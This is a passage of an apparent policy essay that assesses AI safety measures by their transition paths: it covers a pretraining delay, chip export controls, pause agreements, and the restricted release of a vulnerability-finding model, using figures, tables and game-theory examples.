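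Gan also asks whether capability research should give up compute instead. That would slow development and give safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it is finished. If customers would receive more than about 63.5% of the lab's compute once that research is finished, it is better to take the extra safety compute from them. Below that share, capability research should contribute as well.

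The answer also depends on how much of its compute the lab already devotes to research, and it reverses when that share exceeds about 64%. One frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of compute spending going to something other than serving paying customers. For a lab like that, a slowdown may be the cheaper way to fund safety. At the 11.5% budget, though, the choice hardly affects the outcome. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

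An assessor can use the 51% as a second baseline. A government that proposes a pause should be able to show how much the delay adds to the benefit of moving the compute. In Gan's scenario it adds a lot, since the year-long pause at the start leaves a risk of 15%. If a pause sends all compute to customers, the government gets the delay but loses most of the safety research.

### A delay of six weeks

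On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

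A day later, Lifland reported the AI Futures Project's forecast that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay, but six weeks is still about fifteen times as long.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while two to three days is the delay to capabilities that may arrive several models later. Anthropic continued its research and development, so its staff could keep looking for better methods and testing them on existing models. By January they will have six more weeks of results, and probably more chips, to use in the run.

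The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. Suppose the model would make their work 6% faster. If it arrives six weeks late, they do 42 days of research without that help and lose about two and a half days of progress. This calculation is much simpler than the group's own model, but it shows how a long delay to one step can barely change the final date.

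A rule that directly affects research causes a longer delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland forecasts that such a wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as law, the forecast delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and researchers go without more help each time as the models improve.

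As a slowdown, then, the six-week delay achieved very little, but it may have achieved more by moving staff to safety work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety projects. If Gan's central figure for safety research applied to the company today, and the extra staff made that research 50% faster, six weeks of their work would cut the later hazard from its models by about 6%. Nobody has measured Gan's figure or the speedup, but the example shows that the benefit of a delay need not depend on how far it pushes back dangerous capabilities.

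Even the six-week figure depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise, which outsiders cannot see. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay could be close to zero. Verified disclosures of how the company used its compute before and after November would help answer the question.

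## Assessing chip export controls and the reactions of rivals

A government that pauses its own developers has to worry about foreign rivals catching up. Chip export controls directly limit the compute those rivals can buy. But foreign buyers can stock up before the controls start, evade them later, and eventually buy chips made in their own country, so the controls' effect depends heavily on when it is measured.

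In an invented example, a country imports 100,000 AI chips a year. At the start of year 1, the supplier's government announces an export ban that will begin in year 2. Buyers import 160,000 chips in year 1, install 100,000 and store the rest. Smugglers bring in 10,000 in year 2 and 20,000 a year after that. Domestic factories, which had few customers before the ban, make 20,000 comparable chips in year 3 and raise their output by 30,000 each year after that. Without the ban, buyers would have kept importing 100,000 a year.

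| Year | New chips bought or made (thousands) | Chips installed since the start (thousands) | The same without the ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 170 | 200 | −15% |
| 3 | 40 | 210 | 300 | −30% |
| 4 | 70 | 280 | 400 | −30% |
| 6 | 130 | 510 | 600 | −15% |
| 8 | 190 | 860 | 800 | +8% |
| 10 | 250 | 1,330 | 1,000 | +33% |

Someone who looked at purchases in year 1 would conclude that the ban had backfired. It would look like a success in year 3 and a failure again by year 8. An end-state comparison uses only the last rows.

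### The record since October 2022

The real path has been messier, because the United States has changed its rules almost every year. In 2022 it began requiring licenses to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker versions that the rule did not cover.

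The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly a weaker model called the A800, because they feared tighter rules. About $1 billion worth was due in 2023 and the rest in 2024. A tighter rule in October 2023 covered the A800, so the 2024 deliveries now needed licenses.

The same thing happened faster in 2025. The US government halted sales of Nvidia's next China model, the H20, in April and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending that April show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the halt and another $2.5 billion that the company could not ship. A buyer that has been through two such reversals has good reason to buy more chips than it needs whenever sales are allowed.

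The evidence of a shortage is weaker. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. The large US lead in AI compute does not prove a shortage, since American companies have spent far more on compute.

Evasion of the controls has been extensive. In *No Red Flags*, the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is around a million chips. Chinese companies have also legally rented chips in other countries. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies.

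Domestic production came last. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. So almost three years after the first controls, China was still early in the substitution stage.

The United States then loosened its rules again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, although it still had approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Because the rules have changed over time, any estimate of what the controls achieved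 needs to specify which year's rules it covers.

### Rules for the time in between

The newest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and mainly targets the renting of computing power. BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, says the aim is to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the flagship of 2022. The rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

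BIS released the rule only four days before it took effect, which left little time to stock up. Some shipments already in transit have 30 days to arrive, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A Chinese lab that expects to lose its rented chips therefore has a reason to hurry through its largest training runs this winter. But AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate that customers and suppliers had already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December.

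China has tried a different way to handle the interim. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps.

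A draft like this would normally encourage companies to move technology abroad before the final list takes effect. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until that happens. Registration does not prevent a rush to export, but it lets the ministry see one starting and bring the final rules forward.

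The registration requirement has two gaps. Chinese officials had been discussing limits in closed-door talks since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Financial Times reported the talks on July 21, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes, so companies had almost three months' public warning before they had to register anything. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A developer that expects a restriction may therefore be able to avoid it by publishing early.

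### Does the gap in compute matter now or later?

People who support chip controls usually expect the next few years to be decisive. In the invented example, the ban would weaken China most in years 3 and 4, when China would have 30% fewer chips than without it. If AI reached a decisive level of capability in those years, it would hardly matter who made the most chips in year 10.

Critics of the controls care more about their effects after ten years. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues to investors that the restrictions may help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip companies in a way that subsidies never could. If so, the lasting effect of the controls will be a strong Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

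The two sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the ban, because they expect decisive capabilities at different dates. Someone who expected them in year 4 would favour the ban, and someone who expected them in year 10 would oppose it. If the two years were equally likely, the ban would do about as much harm as good, since the 30% shortfall in year 4 roughly offsets the 33% surplus in year 10.

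Each side also needs a further assumption. Supporters have to believe that an advantage at the decisive moment would last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that technological leads last, noting that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri is arguing against deregulating AI to win a race, but the figure is also a problem for supporters of controls. They can reply that a small gap in test scores might become a large one if AI begins to speed up AI research, since that would favor whoever had the most chips.

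Critics have to assume that the Chinese chip industry would not have grown without the controls. China was subsidising it long before 2022, so some of the growth they blame on the controls belongs in the baseline path. The United States also restricts sales of the equipment that chip factories use. If these restrictions halved the growth of domestic output in the example, from 30,000 extra chips a year to 15,000, the country would overtake its baseline in year 12 instead of year 8. Anyone who expects decisive capabilities in year 10 would then have reason to support the ban.

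Having fewer chips may also slow a rival less than expected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower, six months behind the leader, to the scenario from the previous section. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, though the follower has less to learn as the gap closes.

| Restriction on the follower | Longest pause before the follower draws level | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses that long |
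|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Spread of the leader's ideas halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

Gan uses the middle two rows as proxies for hardware controls and the last as a proxy for better security at the leader's labs. In this scenario, keeping research secret gains more time than restricting chips. But Gan infers the 81% from assumptions about the follower's lag and catch-up time, and does not compare the measures' costs.

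### Why a rival might act early

A rival can retaliate much faster than it can build factories. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced new measures, including controls on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers depend on, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. After talks between the two governments, China suspended several of the measures on November 7 for about a year, according to Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade*. The confrontation lasted less than six weeks, so a comparison of the years before and after would miss it.

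The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how an expected shift in power can lead to war. Suppose two countries share a resource worth 10 a year for ten years. Either can start a war, which destroys a fifth of the remaining value and gives the rest to the winner. The stronger country has a 70% chance of winning today, so its expected value from fighting now is 0.7 × 80 = 56. Next year its chance of winning will be only 20%.

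By then, 90 of the original 100 will remain. The rising country could expect 0.8 × 72, or 57.6, from a war, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the declining country with at most 10 this year and 32.4 afterwards, or 42.4 in total. It does better by fighting now, when it can expect 56, even though the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared. The rising country would promise it a bigger share to avoid the war, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

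Whether the shift leads to war depends on its speed. If the declining country's chance of winning fell by ten percentage points a year for five years, the rising country could credibly leave it as much as 66, and peace would be possible. The odds at the beginning and the end are the same whether the shift is fast or slow, so comparing end states can't show which one leads to war.

With chip controls, either government could be the declining side. In the table, the importing country has reason to act before the shortage begins, and the supplier has reason to act before year 8. Introducing controls gradually is less threatening than imposing them suddenly, because power shifts more slowly, but it gives buyers time to stockpile and prepare in other ways.

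Strategists had a similar argument during the Cold War. When Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles in 1983, each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so both had a strong reason not to start a war. Reagan hoped for a future in which defences would stop any attack. Many strategists feared that the transition could be more dangerous than either relying on retaliation or having such defences in place.

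Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200. The table shows how many would reach a country's cities.

| Warheads each side can stop | If the rival attacks first, with 1,000 | If the country attacks first and the rival retaliates with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, whoever attacks first escapes retaliation, so in a crisis both sides have a reason not to wait. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, acknowledged in 1985 that the transition would be tricky and wanted the two superpowers to manage it together. Others thought deep cuts in offensive missiles would have to come first. The superpowers never made the transition, so the debate shows how a dangerous middle stage can arise, but not how likely war would have been. The equivalent for AI would be a lead large enough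 to frighten a rival but too small to protect the leader from the rival's response.

### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

Rivals may also slow down voluntarily if they fear a catastrophe enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when this would happen. They have companies in mind, but think their results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, unlike the static race models described earlier, developers can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

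Each of the two developers chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the more capable developer is ahead of safety. A developer's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on its size:

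- Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because each developer would rather race even if its rival does the same.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer gains by slowing down even when its rival does not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 per period. Between them, the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the speed of safety and lets its rival catch up. The leader is better off for doing so if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

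Whether the leader slows down also depends on the starting point. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up so much growth, and taking so much risk in the meantime, that the leader keeps racing even in the equilibrium that would otherwise lead to pacing. Two developers who would have held back early on may therefore be unwilling to do so later.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a new capability only after a delay, a developer that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.7 per period, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can be sustained only if the delay is at most 0.2 of a period. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.6 of a period, because cheating is also more dangerous for the cheat. Independent evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten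 the delay, but they could not guarantee pacing, since racing remains an equilibrium at any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is hard to apply to chip controls. In its pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level with the leader and only then slows down, whereas controls are meant to keep it behind. Both developers in the model have the same top speed, so it does not show what a follower would do if it had no hope of catching up.

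### How long an agreement can last

Two governments could instead agree to pause together and check on each other. In Gan's scenario, a joint 24-month pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, provided that the first country to finish development can end the danger from both. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it is complete, the pause lowers the chance only to 79%.

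The agreement becomes harder to enforce over time. Both countries stop improving their models, so the capability gap between them stays the same and doesn't reveal the problem. But their compute keeps growing, so the time the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two.

In Gan's numerical example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other country resumes racing. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheat at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, so by then they have to work about twice as intensively. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5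 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, and after month 18.9 the necessary inspections cost more than that.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months instead of being immediate | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
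| Follower's own research is about twice as strong | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The last two rows, in which the follower also relies less on the leader's ideas, connect the agreement to chip controls. While a control keeps the follower short of compute, cheating is slow, so inspectors have more time. If the control eventually leads the follower to build a large chip industry of its own, an agreement becomes harder to sustain. A government that wants both the control and an agreement would do best to negotiate during the shortage, around years 3 and 4 of the earlier example.

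The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. The example also assumes that a follower wins something important just by overtaking a paused leader. In the scenario, the leader could wait out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated, and the leader would still reach the final model first, in month 39.6. If only the final model matters, the follower has much less to gain by cheating.

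The threat to restart also has to be believable. If an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, and the follower knows it. Safety research makes a race less deadly as the pause goes on, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. With the scenario's own risks and the usual inspection cost, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The two countries would have to maintain the pause for the first six months without that threat.

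The AI Futures Project's Plan A is far more ambitious. It envisions a US–China agreement in 2029, a pause beginning in 2035 and a restart in 2040. A fixed inspection standard would not be enough for a five-year pause. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year would barely work at the start, but a follower that started cheating in month 12 could overtake the leader more than three months before the inspectors' deadline.

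## Assessing the restricted release of a powerful model

A developer can also finish a powerful model and then limit who may use it. Anthropic did this on April 7, 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company's announcement separated the end state from the path. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) describes the previous twenty years of computer security as a "relatively stable security equilibrium" that such models could upset. The company expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run and software to be safer than it is today, but it warns that "the transitional period will be fraught". Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* calls the expected outcome a steady state and says nobody knows what will break on the way there.

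Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations first. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the initial partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. As with a pause, an end-state comparison would count the delay only as a loss and favour releasing the model to everyone at once.

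### What a head start is worth

The value of this policy depends on how long the head start lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time. In a hypothetical example, the world's software contains 10,000 serious flaws that would have been very hard to find without the new model, and defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows how many flaws remain unfixed when attackers get a comparable model.

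| Length of the head start | Half the open flaws fixed every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5,000 | 7,071 | 8,909 |
| 12 months | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,937 |
| 18 months | 1,250 | 3,536 | 7,071 |

If fixing flaws is slow, even 18 months of restricted release achieves little. But that alone doesn't make a general release better, because attackers would then have all 10,000 flaws to exploit on the first day.

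One clear advantage of general release is that many more defenders can use the model. Suppose they halve the number of open flaws every 12 months with general access and every 24 months with restricted access. We can measure the danger in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for a month while attackers have the model. General release leads to about 173,000 flaw-months in total. The flaws still open after a 12-month restriction lead to about 122,000.

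Attackers can still do damage during those 12 months, using older models and their own skills. If they do 20% as much damage per open flaw as they would with the new model, the head start adds about 20,000 flaw-months, and restriction is the safer policy. If they do 70% as much, it adds 71,000, and general release is safer. The two policies are equal at 50%, which is 12 months divided by 24. A longer head start widens the gap between the policies but doesn't change which one is better.

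An assessor has to compare how much the restriction slows defenders with how much it weakens attackers. Only an attack that caused an irreversible loss would enter the survival formula, and people can recover from most hacks.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. It reports the results on a public dashboard. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

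| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. The backlog tripled, and at that rate of patching maintainers would need almost four years to clear it. By November they had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported since April, roughly the share expected in the slowest column of the invented example. But many of the reports were only weeks old, so that share makes fixing look somewhat slower than it is.

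Some reports are also wrong, and Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers 34 reports from Anthropic about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had them analysed. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were minor ones, and nine still awaited a verdict. If only a quarter of the unchecked reports were real, as the settled cases at curl suggest, the backlog would be about 2,000 flaws, or 20 months of work. Curl is a single, carefully maintained project, so the true share could be quite different.

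Poireault reports a lower count from the security company VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind the dashboard, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard shows 629 because it counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, including those the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

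General release would probably not have sped up the fixing of open-source software by much. In the May update, Anthropic wrote that the limit was now how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast anyone could find them. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Giving everyone the model would have sent more reports to the same volunteers.

Companies that own their code can move much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft's monthly security releases covered 975 flaws in September and 1,415 in October, up from an average of about 100 before June. Outsiders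 can't tell how many of those Microsoft found with Mythos.

These cases show what companies outside the group might have done with the same access, but those companies still had other tools. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The restriction therefore probably slowed defenders less than it did in the invented example.

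A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can briefly put everyone else in more danger because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to discover new flaws (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). In February, a group began exploiting a flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. A rush of patches therefore makes the transition safer for people who update at once but more dangerous for those who update slowly.

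### What 100,000 flaws can and cannot show

Organisations around the world assign numbers to newly discovered flaws, which provides a public count well beyond Anthropic's work. The count for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck, which made the count, says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far this year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

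The share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the total number of flaws doubled, so about twice as many were exploited. Other lists show smaller increases. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% in a year. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

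The percentage of published flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now assign identifiers to flaws. This raises the published total, and so lowers the percentage, without making anyone less safe.

So the path since April has been rougher than the one before it, though by much less than the number of new flaws suggests. Nobody knows how much rougher or smoother the restricted release made it, because nobody can observe the baseline path, in which Anthropic released the model to everyone in April. The low share of flaws exploited also comes from a period when few attackers can have had a model like Mythos, so it isn't evidence of what they would do with one.

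The figures are even weaker evidence about the end state. At 100,000 a year, researchers would find all the flaws that AI can detect in old software within three years if there were 300,000 of them, but would need a century if there were 10 million. The long run that Anthropic describes would be close in the first case, yet the count for 2026 would be the same in both. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security unit of the network company Cisco, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to Hinton. A falling count over several years would support them, provided that people were still searching as hard and new software did not contain as many flaws as the old.

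### How long did the head start last?

According to an article in War on the Rocks, Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programmes and uncontrolled actors would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had an equally dangerous model and would not release it to the public either.

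The head start over each attacker ends when that attacker can use a model this capable, not when a second cautious company builds one. Theft or carelessness can give an attacker access long before rivals catch up. Just Security reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. It also argued that restriction "only buys time", since Chinese developers have repeatedly matched US models within months.

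By October 6, almost exactly six months after the launch, Anthropic was itself widening access, with three tiers for qualified security professionals. Less than a month later, its dashboard still showed thousands of reported flaws without a patch. If attackers got a comparable model at the early end of the estimate, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched when they got it.

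### The critics' case

Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He pointed out that a security company, Aisle, had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If so, attackers could have found them too, and restricting one model would have protected very little. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that Aisle had told the smaller models exactly where to look, and that those models often reported flaws in code that had none. An attacker would get little use from a tool that works only when someone already knows where the flaw is.

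In June, Schneier added in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Later figures support part of this criticism. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's published flaws, about 0.5%, and identifies only two as exploited. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

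The 0.5% leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly fixed in their own products, so it understates what the model did. Still, most of the year's discoveries did not depend on access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models in general went from finding under 20% of the flaws in an academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

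Attackers must also exploit the flaws they find, however, and Schneier and Anthropic largely agree that AI is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Schneier wrote that it is easier for AI to find a flaw for repair than to find it and turn it into an attack, which gives defenders an advantage for now. In its April post, Anthropic described its public models as very good at finding flaws but much less effective at exploiting them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI had been used in attacks by July. In terms of the earlier example, attackers without Mythos may have been nearly as good at finding flaws as attackers with it, but well short of half as dangerous overall. If so, the restriction was worthwhile, but its value shrinks as public models learn to exploit flaws.

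The publicity may have had effects of its own. Anthropic says the project prompted many organisations outside the group to search their own code with public models, which is a benefit even if the company's motives were commercial. But the publicity also showed attackers what such models can do.

Critics of the announcement may still agree with its forecast. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier's website, calls Mythos a real but incremental step and says defence will probably win eventually, after what could be a few years of constant hacks. It adds that one end state may not fit everything. Phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to update, but the owners of many internet-connected cars, refrigerators and electrical transformers rarely update them or cannot. A head start for finding and fixing flaws does almost nothing to protect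 such equipment, which the essay recommends putting behind tightly controlled firewalls instead.

### Learning by waiting, testing or using

A restricted release also gives a developer time to learn. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before allowing general use of models like Mythos. Economists disagree about whether the chance to learn is a reason to adopt a technology slowly or quickly.

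Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that speeds up growth but could also cause a disaster. They find that when society learns about the risk over time, it should adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, then the faster the technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that when people learn about AI's harms by using it, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, and the case is stronger if they can reverse the adoption. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles propose testing AI systems before release and making developers liable for the harm they cause.

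These conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. Suppose full use of a new model brings benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 60 a year. Using it without knowing whether it is harmful loses 2 a year on average. After the first year, society decides whether to use it for five more. If people have learned that it is safe, those years are worth 50. If they have learned that it is harmful, or learned nothing, they do not use it.

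| Policy in the first year | People learn the answer with time | A small test reveals the answer | The chance of learning equals the share of people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of people use it | 39.9 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Everyone uses it | 38 | 38 | 38 |

Waiting is best in the first column, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis. A test is best in the second, and the rapid adoption that Gans recommends is best in the third. All three columns use the same benefits, harms and probabilities.

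The table assumes that people can stop using the model once they know it is harmful. If they could not, releasing it to everyone would be worth −12 no matter how they learned, because a harmful model would go on doing damage for five more years. Releasing it to nobody would then be better even in the third column.

Project Glasswing fits the middle column in one respect. Within six weeks, use by about 50 partners had shown that the main obstacle was repairing flaws rather than finding them, which nobody could have learned without using the model. But Anthropic feared misuse, and it had chosen its partners because they were unlikely to attack anyone. The test therefore could not show how much damage criminals would do with the same model, and a general release would show this only by letting the damage happen.

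Whether the release is reversible depends on how people access the model. Anthropic runs it on computers it controls or through cloud companies, so it can cut off a user or close a whole access tier. But attackers would still know about the flaws they had already found, and Anthropic couldn't recall a stolen copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

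## Assessing a regulation that takes effect in stages

Phasing in a regulation gives companies time to prepare and lets them follow the old rules in the meantime. Different duties start on different dates, so there are several adjustment periods instead of one. An end-state comparison covers only the situation after the last deadline, so it treats a rule that starts protecting people next year the same as one that starts in 2030.

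### What official guidance requires

In Britain, the EU and the United States, government guidance on assessing regulations calls for more than an end-state comparison. Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), officials preparing regulatory impact assessments should count costs and benefits over ten years, separate early capital costs from later running costs, and compare each option with "business as usual", which includes whatever people would do anyway. For many years, the standard British form also had separate boxes for transition costs and average annual costs.

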